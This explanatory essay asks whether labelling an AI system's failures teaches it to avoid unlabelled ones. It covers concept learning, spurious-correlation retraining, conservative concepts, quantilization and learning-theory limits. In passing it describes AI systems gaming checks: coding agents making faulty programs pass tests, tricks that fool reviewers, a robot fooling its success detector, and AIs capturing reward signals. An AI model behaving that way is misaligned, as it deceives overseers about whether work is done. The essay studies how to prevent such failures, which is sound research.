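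Arbital's number puzzle shows that poorly chosen examples can mislead a learner that trusts its teacher. The positive examples are all prime, which suggests the rule is "prime numbers", since a teacher who meant "odd numbers" would probably have included 9 or 15. But the negative examples are all even, which suggests "odd numbers", since a teacher who meant "prime numbers" would probably have included 9 or 15 as negatives. With a label for 9 as well, the learner could tell which rule is right.

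Standard training methods for neural networks do not include such reasoning about the teacher. Shafto and colleagues note that descriptions of these methods specify how the weights change but generally leave out where the data come from. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) tries to add this reasoning. The researchers asked people to teach patterns in text by giving strings that matched and strings that did not. The helpful examples came in clusters, and a proof of concept showed that an existing learning algorithm could use this clustering. It is less clear whether the same would work for something as loosely defined as cheating.

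### Selecting a concept the network already has

If a learner already has the intended concept, the labels only have to distinguish it from the learner's other concepts. The best-known evidence that this can happen in neural networks comes from image classifiers that rely on misleading clues.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used a dataset called Waterbirds, in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its makers pasted pictures of birds onto photographs of land or water. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so a network can do well in training by relying on the background. A network trained in the usual way was right 98.1% of the time on average, but only 74.9% of the time on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

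The network might have failed to learn what the birds look like, or it might have learned this and given it too little weight. To find out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of the data in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%. When they tested it on birds against plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. It had learned to recognise the birds almost as well, but the background outweighed the bird in its predictions.

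Kirichenko and colleagues repaired the network by replacing only its last layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, or features, and the last layer uses a weighted sum of these to choose an answer. The researchers trained the new layer on images kept out of the original training, using every image from the smallest of the four groups and the same number from each of the others. This set was small compared with the number of features, so they penalised large weights, which pushed the weights on unneeded features towards zero. They repeated this with ten random selections of images and averaged the weights.

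The same method worked to varying degrees on three other datasets:

| Task | Misleading clue | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Sex of the person | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Whether two sentences contradict each other | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mentions of groups such as women or Muslims | 55.6% | 70.1% |

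Average accuracy fell on all four, by between 0.7 and 4.9 percentage points, because the clues had helped in most cases. The results roughly matched those of Group DRO, a leading method at the time, which trains the whole network and requires a group label for every training image.

The balanced set works for much the same reason as a near miss. It contains both kinds of bird on both kinds of background, so the background no longer predicts the answer. But it also includes every group in the Waterbirds test, so success there does not show that the network can avoid kinds of error that the retraining did not cover. In another experiment, more relevant to that question, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a general image classifier on objects with randomly swapped backgrounds. The classifier became better at recognising objects placed in front of paintings, which the retraining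 had not included. On a collection of images that differed in ways other than background, the gain was small even with 45,000 retraining images.

Sometimes the network had not learned the intended feature well enough. In one set of tests, each image had an easy clue in the top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, and the real subject in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the answer perfectly in training, retraining the last layer recovered a good classifier for simple subjects, such as other digits or clothes, but not for cars and trucks. Even a network trained only on the top halves had features that could classify those simple subjects about 92% of the time, so some of the apparent knowledge came from general features useful for any shape. Retraining also only partly corrected networks that recognise objects by texture instead of shape. It raised the share of decisions based on shape from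 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on images without the usual textures raised it to 81.4%.

Later work has supported and qualified these findings. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a study by Izmailov and others, which found that ordinary training produced features about as good as those from specialised methods on several problems. They also cite a method by Qiu and others that doesn't need a balanced set and instead gives more weight to held-out images on which the network does badly. However, in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to realistic medical data and concluded that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but left the classifier susceptible to misleading clues.

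Large language models probably have many of the concepts developers care about, as METR's questions to o3 and Hamdan and Yuret's experiment both suggest. Training can also bring out a broad concept that nobody intended. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct leads it to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

But a model with broad knowledge also has more rival concepts that could fit the labels. It may represent both "cheating" and "what reviewers call cheating", which agree on every case that the reviewers judge correctly. To separate them, a developer needs correctly labelled examples that the reviewers would get wrong. This was easy with Waterbirds because anyone can see both the bird and the background. For cheating, experts could recheck the reviewers' work, but that would not help with tricks that also fool the experts.

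### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong later developed his proposal about patches into a research programme he calls *concept extrapolation*. He explains most fully when it should work in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview with Daniel Filan for AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. He starts from what he calls *model splintering*, which happens when features that a system used to define its goal no longer occur together. Concept extrapolation means extending the goal sensibly to the new situation.

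In Armstrong's example, pictures of smiling people have the word "happy" written on them, and pictures of unsmiling people have the word "sad". An AI receives a reward for the happy pictures. At first it does not matter whether the reward depends on the face or the word. Then the AI gains the ability to change the words, so it can write "happy" on a picture of an unsmiling person. Armstrong wants the AI to detect that the face and the word no longer always match, and to produce several possible explanations of what the reward was for. An ordinary classifier would have learned only one of them in training.

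Unlabelled data can reveal which candidate rules are worth considering. Armstrong describes images with one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either digit would also be enough to classify the images. If the system is then given many unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it can infer that the top and bottom digits are the features that vary separately. If it is given images with the left and right halves swapped, other features matter. A developer could save labels by having the system find the cases on which its candidate rules disagree and labelling only those.

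However, Armstrong regards "ask a human" as a stopgap for present systems, and thinks most of the difficulty lies in getting the right candidate onto the list rather than in choosing between candidates. He considers the problem mostly solved if an AI is unsure whether people want happy humans or videos of happy humans. The videos will always fit the training data best, because the data consist of videos. But he strongly believes that actual human happiness will be among the next-best explanations for an AI with a good model of the world, far ahead of, say, stock prices. If so, a developer could exclude the rules about capturing the reward signal and get something close to the intended goal, which would answer the objection about the reward button. Armstrong acknowledged that he had not proved this, and he gave only 40% odds that a formula could define such rules clearly enough to exclude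 them.

When the right choice remains unclear, a system can try to satisfy several candidates at once. Armstrong suggests giving each one diminishing returns, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores, so that a slight improvement on one can't make up for a terrible result on another. An AI unsure whether people wanted paperclips or human flourishing could then produce a good deal of both.

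He thinks no theory shows that extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail, because human values are not pieces of one well-defined whole that a system could recover. He points to successes, such as the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, and to concepts that did not survive, such as the ancient Greek elements of air and fire. In his mathematical version of the problem, it is easy to construct toy cases where extrapolation works and others where it is impossible. The impossible cases mostly have too many candidates and too severe consequences for choosing wrongly. Compromise also fails if two candidates are exact opposites, since anything good according to one is bad according to the other.

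Filan pressed Armstrong on that last case. Suppose somebody has always wanted a higher bank balance. One candidate rule is that they always will, and another is that they will want a lower balance once the Bitcoin blockchain, which keeps growing, passes a certain length. Their behaviour so far fits both rules, and beyond that length the two cancel out. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore reversals for which it has no evidence, just as people do when they predict that the sun will rise. He would justify this partly by the second rule's greater complexity, and partly by the fact that human values don't generally reverse for no reason and that people would say they don't want them to. A developer has to supply these assumptions about people, or the system has to learn them from elsewhere, because no label from before the reversal could distinguish the two rules.

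## The case for teaching what is wanted instead

A model given a list of labelled failures has to infer which other solutions each label covers. Some researchers prefer methods that leave it less to infer. A developer could train the model on good solutions and have it accept only new ones that closely resemble them. Or the developer could state the principle behind the labels and the reasons for it, so that the model can apply the principle to cases it hasn't seen. Both proposals aim to prevent failures that the developer hasn't thought of.

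### Simple and narrow rules

Arbital uses the name *conservative concept* for a rule that is fairly simple and accepts as few cases as possible. The four rules that fit the labels in its number puzzle show why a developer would want both properties:

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts | Unlabelled numbers it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many | 7, 21, 9⁹⁹⁹ and so on |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
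| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | None |

"All odd numbers" is the simplest rule, but it accepts 9⁹⁹⁹, which has 954 digits and is nothing like the examples. A system that follows the bare list, the narrowest rule, can never produce anything new. Arbital counts the two rules in between as conservative. The primes rule is slightly more complicated and narrower. How much simplicity to give up for narrowness is a matter of judgement that depends on the learner. A learner with no concept of a prime number would probably find the list of four simpler.

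A survey of research problems by Taylor and colleagues (2016) gives a similar example with screwdrivers. A system learns from 10,000 scans of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other things. If it learns the simplest rule, it may make extremely tiny screwdrivers because they are cheap. If it learns the narrowest rule, it may report that it can't make any, since it can't reproduce a scanned one exactly. Taylor and colleagues wanted a rule in between, but were unsure whether "conservative concepts" formed a natural category.

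### Showing good burritos instead of listing poisons

A learner can exclude faults without any negative examples by keeping its rule narrow. Trinity College's *CPSC 352 -- Artificial Intelligence* course notes describe a standard algorithm that starts with a rule that accepts nothing, then loosens it just enough to accept each positive example. The algorithm ignores negative examples, which is safe if the learner can express the correct rule, because the rule it learns is then never broader than the correct one.

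Suppose such a learner describes each burrito by which of 20 ingredients it contains, and six of the 20 are poisonous. The developer shows it five good burritos. Four harmless ingredients, such as beans and cheese, appear in some of the five but not in others, and the other 16 ingredients never appear. The learner's rule therefore makes the four optional and forbids the 16, including all six poisons. The developer didn't need to mention poison or know that those six ingredients were poisonous.

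But the rule also forbids ten harmless ingredients, so it accepts only 16 (2⁴) of the 16,384 (2¹⁴) safe combinations, or about one in a thousand. The developer can widen the rule by showing good burritos with other ingredients, and each new ingredient doubles the number of burritos it accepts. A single good burrito containing all ten would make the rule accept all 16,384 safe combinations and still reject any burrito with poison in it.

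The developer now has to show what may vary instead of listing what may go wrong. This is often easier, and omissions are less serious. If the developer forgets to show that a burrito can contain mushrooms, somebody misses out on a mushroom burrito, whereas forgetting to list ricin as an unwanted ingredient could kill somebody.

The example is tidier than most real problems, because the learner needs a feature that detects each poison and the ingredients must act independently. If two harmless ingredients were dangerous together, the rule could accept the combination after seeing each one separately. A learner can also never tell from positive examples that its rule is too broad. Gold's theorem makes this limitation precise for languages.

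For a coding agent, narrowness may have much worse consequences than a missed lunch. An agent that has seen only short repairs might reject a good rewrite of the whole program, and people often use AI because they want a solution they haven't thought of. A commenter on Arbital warned that a conservative agent would be at a "significant disadvantage" compared with an unrestricted one, and preferred to work first on making imitation of people effective. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) argues that an aligned AI would need the kind of extrapolation Armstrong proposed. Such extrapolation would reduce the harm from narrowness, but the developer would again depend on the system to generalise correctly.

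### Conservative plans

A harmless burrito can still come from a dangerous process, so Arbital applies the same idea to plans. A conservative planner prefers steps that resemble ones people have approved before, or ones that normally produce the result. It would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building molecular machinery to assemble a burrito. If it had watched human players run around in a computer game and then had to move a box across a room, it would stay on the ground even if it could fly.

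Sometimes an unusual step has advantages, for instance when every ordinary plan has worse side effects. The system could then flag the step and ask the user to check it.

Conservative planning might also catch mistakes in other safeguards. Suppose an AI is told to paint cars pink and to limit its side effects, and it finds a loophole in the second rule that lets it turn all matter within reach into pink cars. Taking stars apart for materials is unlike any step that people have approved, so a conservative planner wouldn't do it automatically.

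Familiar methods are not always safe, however. Arbital considers an AI whose task is to produce smiles. With a simple concept of a smile, it might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces. With a conservative concept and conservative planning, it might produce smiles only on real people who feel pleasure, and only by existing means, such as heroin. Arbital claims only that this outcome is closer to the intended goal than the smiley faces are.

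### Measuring unnaturalness

In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Jessica Taylor proposed a way to measure how far a system departs from its examples. In her thought experiment, a system has files that specify every atom in a set of training burritos, and a machine that can print burritos from such files. With unlimited computing power, the system learns *b* from the files, a probability distribution over possible burritos that reflects how the training burritos came about. If the machine could print anything, the system could draw a burrito at random from *b* and print it, which should be about as safe as making one in the usual way.

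A real machine can print only some burritos, which make up the feasible set *f*. The system can restrict *b* to *f* by discarding everything it can't print and scaling up the remaining probabilities until they add to 1. For any burrito *x* in *f*,

P(*x* | *f*) = P_b(*x*) / P_b(B ∈ *f*)

Here B is a random burrito drawn from *b*, so P_b(B ∈ *f*) is the chance that a natural burrito would be printable. The danger is that *f* might contain only bad burritos. The system's model never gives any burrito a probability of exactly zero, so after the scaling it would be certain to print a bad one. Taylor's warning signal is the number of *bits of unnaturalness*:

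−log₂ P_b(B ∈ *f*)

For illustration, suppose that 70% of natural burritos contain beans, one in a million is contaminated and the rest contain beef:

| What the machine can print | P_b(B ∈ *f*) | Bits of unnaturalness | Chance of contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 100% | 0 | 0.0001% |
| Beef and contaminated | 30% | 1.7 | 0.0003% |
| Contaminated only | 0.0001% | 19.9 | 100% |

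The signal also limits expected harm. With *k* bits of unnaturalness, no burrito becomes more than 2^*k* times as likely as it was under *b*, so if harm is never negative, expected harm can rise by at most the same factor. That factor is 8 at three bits and about a million at 20 bits, where the guarantee helps little unless serious harm is extremely rare among natural burritos.

The same limit on probability ratios can apply to a system trying to get a high score. According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor proved that the best choice under such a limit is a *quantilizer*. It picks at random from, say, the top 1% of actions, in proportion to how likely each originally was, so no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as before.

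This would help with the earlier problem of choosing from many candidates. With the 95% filter, the top scorer was unwanted 99.4% of the time, but a random choice from the top 1% of survivors would be unwanted about 5% of the time. However, Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to find a distribution in which a random action is safe and a random action from the top 1% is likely to solve the task.

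Taylor raised several problems with her own measure. Every new way of making burritos produces some that older methods would hardly ever have produced. These may be harmless, but they score as unnatural, so the system could end up unable to make anything except near copies. Unnaturalness also adds up across burritos, so if 100 independent burritos have one bit each, the batch has 100 bits. And a single bit is enough to discard half of all natural burritos, so an AI that could foresee each burrito's distant consequences might keep only the half that would turn out badly.

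### The radioactive burrito

Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, described how an accidental feature of the examples could distort Taylor's measure. In his example, a distant gamma-ray burst raises the level of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, throughout the food chain. Every training burrito contains the extra carbon-14, so the system learns it as a feature of burritos. By the time the system has to make its own burrito, the radiation has faded. No burrito it can make fits *b*, and Armstrong describes the unnaturalness as infinite. Under Taylor's assumption that nothing has zero probability, it would be finite but enormous.

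The developers might respond by giving the machine more options. Suppose bits of tin foil sometimes got into the training burritos, so *b* allows some metal. The machine could then fill a burrito with nanomachines that filter out ordinary carbon-12 until the level of carbon-14 looks right. This lowers the measured unnaturalness, even though a burrito full of nanomachines is much stranger than a normal one.

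Taylor replied that such burritos should also count as very unnatural, because natural burritos don't contain nanomachines. Armstrong agreed that they were unnatural. But the examples varied in metal content and all had the same radioactivity, so *b* allowed the nanomachines and ruled out normal burritos. He added that he should perhaps have chosen a better example.

Taylor's reply answers only part of the objection, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose *b* gives normal burritos a total probability of 10⁻³⁰ and burritos with nanomachines 10⁻¹². A machine that can print only normal burritos has about 100 bits of unnaturalness. If it can print both kinds, the figure falls to about 40, and practically every burrito it prints will contain nanomachines. Forty bits should still alarm a developer, which supports Taylor's reply. But a developer who kept adding options to lower the figure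 would be making the system more dangerous.

### Whether existing methods would be enough

Readers of Arbital's page asked whether conservatism was anything more than a strong aversion to *false positives*, cases that the learner accepts but shouldn't. Yudkowsky answered that every classifier is supposed to avoid these, so a useful proposal has to specify how. One reader suggested minimising a quantity like this:

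100(1 − λ) × false-positive rate + (1 − λ) × false-negative rate + λ × complexity

The weight λ determines how much simplicity matters. In the number puzzle, all four rules fit every label, so each has zero for both error rates on the training data, and multiplying either rate by 100 changes nothing. The rules' scores differ only because of complexity, so the simplest rule, "all odd numbers", scores best.

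The penalty would work better if the training data contained the strange cases the system might later encounter. Another reader pointed to *adversarial training*, which adds inputs designed to fool the classifier. But as Taylor and colleagues note, people may find such inputs hard to label correctly, and models trained on many of them can still be fooled by others.

Another approach uses *KWIK* ("knows what it knows") learning, in which the learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and classifies a case only if they all agree. Otherwise, it asks a person. Taylor and colleagues suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of cases that such a learner would accept without asking.

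Suppose the learner in the number puzzle dismisses the bare list as too complicated. The other three rules all accept 7, 11 and 17, so the learner can accept these numbers without asking. It would ask about 9, and the answer would either eliminate the primes rule or leave it as the only remaining rule. If the learner also kept the bare list, it would have to ask about 7, 11 and 17 as well.

KWIK learning can guarantee, under certain conditions, that a learner asks only a limited number of questions. But at the time Taylor and colleagues were writing, efficient algorithms existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, and useful guarantees required one of the hypotheses to be correct. If none of a learner's hypotheses took poison into account, they could all rate a poisoned burrito as acceptable, and the learner would accept it without asking.

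Christiano (2016) suggested that the AI should make whatever is most likely to be a burrito, given its uncertainty about what "burrito" means. This differs from making the most burrito-like thing possible. In the number puzzle, 7 fits the three simpler rules and 21 fits only one, so an AI following his suggestion would prefer 7, as a conservative AI would.

Yudkowsky was not convinced that the two approaches always agree. Suppose the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative examples are stale ones. An AI looking for the object most likely to count as positive might make a burrito far fresher than normal, unless one of its hypotheses says that a burrito can be too fresh. It might even learn how people judge burritos and make a bizarre object that looks to them as if it is certainly a burrito. Yudkowsky granted that trying to satisfy many hypotheses at once might turn out to be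 a form of conservatism, but he thought a direct approach might be easier to engineer.

They also disagreed about whether developers need to build in conservatism. Christiano thought this unnecessary if the AI was rewarded by the judge he had proposed. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, an AI seeking reward can learn it and make only things that meet it. Its caution then comes from how it chooses actions, so nobody has to draw a narrow boundary in advance. Yudkowsky thought generalising cautiously from sample burritos would be much simpler than defining an ideal standard that covers every poison people could detect. Conservatism is therefore most useful to a developer who has good examples but no judge to rely on.

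### Searching inside the boundary

Even a narrow concept may include dangerous cases. Arbital acknowledges that a powerful optimiser might find one if it searches everything the rule accepts for the most extreme case by some other measure, such as cost. A narrower concept leaves room for fewer dangerous cases, but a developer who depends on narrowness needs a definition of "conservative" with no loopholes.

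A robotics example shows how a search can exploit a learned idea of success. A commenter on Arbital heard it from Chelsea Finn, whose team had apparently demonstrated how to put a block into a slot. The team trained a robot to recognise success, and then to do something it would recognise as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where its cameras seemed to show the block inside. The commenter believed that the team solved this by giving the robot its joint positions.

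Arbital suggests asking users to check unusual steps, although a user may fail to spot the danger. It also suggests treating a case as exceptional if it is the only acceptable one with the special property the search targets. For example, if tiny burritos were cheapest and only one of them met the rule, that burrito would no longer count as conservative. But this could also go wrong, because anything an AI plans is special in at least one way, which is that the AI planned it.

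### Stating the principle and the reasons

A conservative system avoids bad new solutions by rejecting nearly all new ones. A principle might let it tell the good ones from the bad. Suppose an owner tells a cleaning robot not to break things that people would have to replace. This instruction protects plates as well as vases, but still lets the robot crush an empty egg box. Similarly, a developer could explain to a coding agent that people use tests to find out whether a program works, so making a faulty program pass defeats their purpose. This explanation covers ways of cheating that nobody has labelled, and it still allows honest solutions unlike any the agent has seen.

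A principle can teach a learner much more than a label alone. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to sort 20 poisons into acceptable and unacceptable. If the learner considers each way equally likely, a negative label on botulinum leaves the other 19 poisons undecided. If the developer also explains that botulinum is unacceptable because it poisons people, and that this applies equally to all 20, the only sorting left is the one in which all 20 are unacceptable.

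Explaining what is wanted works only if the learner understands the explanation. Winston's arch program could not have used one, but if a large language model already has the concept the developer has in mind, a sentence may be enough to identify it. A statement of good practice may also be safer training material than the labelled failures in Enkhbayar's experiment, because it need not contain any bad examples for a model to copy.

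*Giving AIs safe motivations* offers another reason to expect instructions to cover a wide range of unwanted behaviour. Most reasonable instructions already forbid the most obvious forms of rogue behaviour, such as sabotage, harming people or trying to take over the world. Developers could also ask instruction-following AIs to look for gaps in draft instructions. Some cases would remain philosophically difficult, and getting an AI to follow the instructions is a separate task.

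A principle can have loopholes too. Arbital discusses telling an AI to avoid all large impacts, so that nobody has to list the harmful ones. "Large" may be much simpler to define than "harmful". But an AI that treats the principle as a quantity to minimise might freeze everything around it, or alter people's brains so that they don't notice what it has done. Knowing the reasons for the principle should help the AI recognise that these plans defeat its purpose, but the AI would still have to act on that knowledge. Anthropic has tested whether training on principles and reasons affects what models do.

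Developers may not have to write the principle themselves. One commenter on Arbital would prefer to have people reject plans with huge side effects and let the system learn from those rejections that such effects are bad. The reply was that early tests might not show whether the system had learned the right principle, especially if they reused the training problems.

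## How many labels does learning theory require?

Learning theorists can work out how many labels a learner needs only after specifying which rules it may choose from. Their oldest results show that negative examples help. A learner given only positive examples may settle on too broad a rule and never discover the mistake, and labelled negatives remove this problem. But these results put no limit on the number of labels. The results are more mixed when labels are counted, because a learner may need only one label to rule out a whole class of unwanted solutions, or one for every member.

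### Why positive examples may not be enough

In 1967, E. Mark Gold introduced a model of learning called *identification in the limit*. Someone picks a target set from a list of candidate sets, which may be infinitely long. The learner knows the list but not the target. It sees the target's members one at a time, in any order, and every member turns up eventually. After each example, the learner names a candidate. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the target.

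Positive examples rule out a candidate set that lacks some member of the target once that member appears. They can never rule out a candidate that contains the whole target and more, because every example fits it. If the target is the set of safe burritos, no number of safe burritos will rule out "all burritos".

The learner could name the narrowest candidate that fits the examples so far. Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. After seeing 12 and 18, the learner names the multiples of 6. If 20 comes next, it switches to the multiples of 2. If the target is the even numbers, it never changes again.

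In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out the condition under which positive examples are enough. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) states it in terms of *tell-tales*. Positive examples are enough if every candidate has a tell-tale, which is a finite set of its members that no smaller candidate inside it contains in full. For the multiples of 6, the number 6 is a tell-tale by itself, because the only other candidates that contain it are the multiples of 1, 2 and 3, which are all wider.

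Many lists fail this condition. *No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) discusses one that models scattered unwanted solutions well. Each candidate accepts everything except a finite set of exceptions, which can be any solutions, so knowing one exception doesn't help predict the others. Suppose that every solution is in fact acceptable. However many the learner has seen, a candidate that rejects only one unseen solution still fits them all. The candidate that accepts everything therefore has no tell-tale, and no learner can reliably identify the target from positive examples.

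Gold also considered a learner that sees every possible case, good or bad, with the correct label. This learner can identify the target in any *countable* list, meaning one whose candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It names the first candidate that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the target differs from it on at least one case, and the learner rules that candidate out when the case appears. Only finitely many candidates come before the target, so the learner eventually names the target and never changes its answer.

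### Finding false statements

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies Gold's model to hallucinations, the false but plausible statements that language models produce. A detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the language model would produce a given statement. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether everything the model can produce is true.

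If the detector sees only true statements, detecting hallucinations is exactly as hard as identifying the set of true statements. A detector that has identified the set can check the model's possible outputs against it, adding one more in each round, until it finds a false one. Conversely, a detector can be used to identify the set by running it on each candidate set as though the candidate were a language model's output. The detector eventually reports a hallucination if the candidate contains a false statement, which eliminates that candidate. The examples eliminate candidates that lack a true statement, and the first candidate left on the list is the target.

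Since most lists fail Angluin's condition, Karbasi and colleagues conclude that detection from true statements alone is usually impossible. One of their examples is mistaken, though their theorems don't depend on it. They say that no detector exists when the candidate sets are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on, but a learner can identify the right set by naming the narrowest one that fits the statements it has seen.

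If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, it can succeed for every countable list. Each time it receives one, it checks whether the model can produce that statement. It reports no hallucinations until it finds a false statement the model can produce, and reports a hallucination from then on. This works because a model that hallucinates can produce at least one false statement, and the detector will eventually receive that statement with its label.

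Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. The proof supports that conclusion less than it may seem to, because the detector never generalises from labelled statements to unlabelled ones. If a model gets a date wrong, the detector catches the error only when that exact statement appears with a label. The method works because every error eventually gets a label. The paper leaves open how many negative examples a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong.

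A developer who labels failures as they are discovered has less information than this detector. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) studies a somewhat similar setting, in which a learner sees examples of a desired language and examples of a harmful one, and must produce new sentences that belong only to the desired one. The paper proves that no learner can identify the safe part of the desired language in this model, and that producing safe sentences is at least as hard as ordinary identification. One likely reason is that the learner never gets confirmation that a sentence is safe. In Gold's labelled model, a positive label establishes that a sentence belongs to the target language, but here a sentence from the desired language may later appear among the harmful examples.

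### Producing good solutions without finding the rule

An agent repairing a program only needs to produce one acceptable repair, not know exactly which repairs are acceptable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that positive examples are enough to learn to produce valid outputs. If the target is any set from a countable list of infinite sets, a learner can reach a point after which everything it produces is a new member of the target.

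Their learner goes down the list of candidates, looking for ones that fit the examples and lie inside every earlier candidate that fits. It then produces a member of the last such candidate it has found. Once it has seen enough examples, the target is one of these candidates. Any that come later lie inside the target, so their members are acceptable too. The learner may never find out which candidate is the target, but choosing one that is too narrow does no harm here. This result is the best theoretical support for teaching by good examples and keeping close to them.

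Learning from positive examples alone can limit the variety of a model's output. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, point out that a model could avoid hallucination by giving the same true sentence every time. They asked whether a learner could produce everything in the target that it had not already seen, and nothing outside the target. For a large class of models, including those that predict one word-piece after another, this is impossible for most lists of possible targets if the learner sees only positive examples. If it also sees negative examples, it is possible for every countable list. A developer who wants an agent to use the full range of acceptable solutions therefore has a theoretical reason to supply negatives.

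The learner might also choose which cases to ask about. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, showed that a learner with unlimited yes-or-no answers can succeed on some collections where positive examples alone are not enough. These collections are uncountable, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method already handles the countable ones.

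### What "in the limit" leaves out

All of these results concern what happens eventually, so they hold even if a learner needs a trillion labels. If an exception turns up only after a billion other cases, a learner that relies on labels will accept it until then.

The learner also can't tell when it has finished. Mansouri and colleagues explain that the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown target and on the order in which the examples arrive. They therefore define a stricter goal, *certifiable* generation, which requires the learner to eventually be able to prove from its examples that everything it could produce will be acceptable, whichever remaining candidate is the target. This is impossible with arbitrary exceptions, because any unseen solution might be one, and so the only solutions the learner can prove acceptable are those it has already seen. A developer in this position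 couldn't tell from any number of good results that training was complete.

Li and colleagues use the same list to show that an eventual guarantee may be of little practical use. The list is countable, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner will eventually stop making mistakes, whatever the exceptions are. But if the learner produces one solution per round for any number of rounds, say 1,000, some finite set of exceptions contains all 1,000 solutions and none of the examples it saw. If that is the true set, the learner was wrong in every round.

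Even for simpler sets, a learner can need far too many examples. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation*, studied how many examples a learner needs for several standard classes of formal language. They found that the number was already infeasible for regular languages, which are among the simplest that computer scientists study.

### Counting the labels a teacher needs

A *version space* is the set of rules that fit the labels a learner has seen. In Mitchell's example, the version space after ten labels contained 2⁸⁶ sets of days. A *teaching set* for a rule is a set of labelled cases that leaves only that rule in the version space. The *teaching dimension* of a class of rules is the size of the smallest teaching set for the rule that needs the most labels.

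The teacher in this model knows the right rule and picks the most informative cases. The learner discards rules that contradict a label and assumes nothing else about the teacher. *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (Goschin, 2012) describes this as the best case for exact learning, so a developer who labels whatever goes wrong can't expect to need fewer labels than this teacher.

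The number of labels required depends on how the rules relate one case to another. Suppose a cook lines up n burritos in order of saltiness, and the rule accepts every burrito up to some limit. A positive label on the saltiest acceptable burrito and a negative label on the next in line are enough to determine all the other labels, however large n is. These two examples form a near miss of the kind Winston recommended.

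Suppose that at most one of n dishes on a menu is safe to eat. If one is safe, a single positive label on it rules out the rest. But if none is safe, the teacher needs n negative labels. Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, explain that any smaller number leaves at least one dish unlabelled, and that dish could be the safe one. The rules in this class need slightly fewer than two labels on average, but its teaching dimension, which is set by the hardest rule to teach, is n.

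If any combination of dishes may be safe, every rule needs n labels, one for each dish on the menu. A label on one dish gives no information about the others, as with Mitchell's unrestricted sets of days.

Unwanted solutions may fall between these extremes. Suppose that all but at most k of n solutions are acceptable, and that the exceptions have nothing in common. When there are exactly k exceptions, k negative labels identify them all, because the learner knows there can be no more. When there are fewer than k, the teacher has to label all n solutions, because any unlabelled solution could be another exception. Most of these labels are positive and only confirm that the other solutions are acceptable.

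### If the learner trusts the teacher

A learner can do without most of those labels by drawing conclusions from what a helpful teacher leaves out. For example, if no dish on the menu has a positive label, the learner can conclude that none is safe, because the teacher would have pointed out a safe one.

The *recursive teaching dimension* measures how many labels this saves. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (Moran, Shpilka and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure for calculating it. The procedure removes the rules with the smallest teaching sets from the class, then removes whichever of the remaining rules now have the smallest teaching sets, and repeats this until no rules are left. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set used along the way.

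On the menu with at most one safe dish, the rules with exactly one safe dish need one label each, so they go first. That leaves only "no dish is safe", which needs no labels because there are no other rules left to exclude. The dimension drops from n to 1.

The same idea helps much less with scattered exceptions. A learner that assumes the fewest exceptions needs no positive labels, so the number of labels falls from n to k. Moran and colleagues cite a result for classes of this kind showing that it cannot fall further in this model. Because the learner trusts the teacher, the developer doesn't have to confirm that everything else is fine, but each unrelated fault still needs its own label. If 100 of 10,000 solutions are unwanted for unrelated reasons, the number of labels falls from as many as 10,000 to 100.

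For a finite class of rules, the recursive teaching dimension equals the number of labels needed by a learner that has a suitable order of preference among the rules. The learner picks the rule it most prefers from those that fit the labels. *Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) compares this preference to a bias and shows that it can matter even more when there are infinitely many rules. Suppose the salt limit can be any amount between 0 and 1 gram. Without a preference, no finite number of labels will identify the limit, because there is always another possible limit between the highest amount labelled acceptable and the lowest labelled unacceptable. If the learner prefers lower limits, one positive label at the exact limit is enough.

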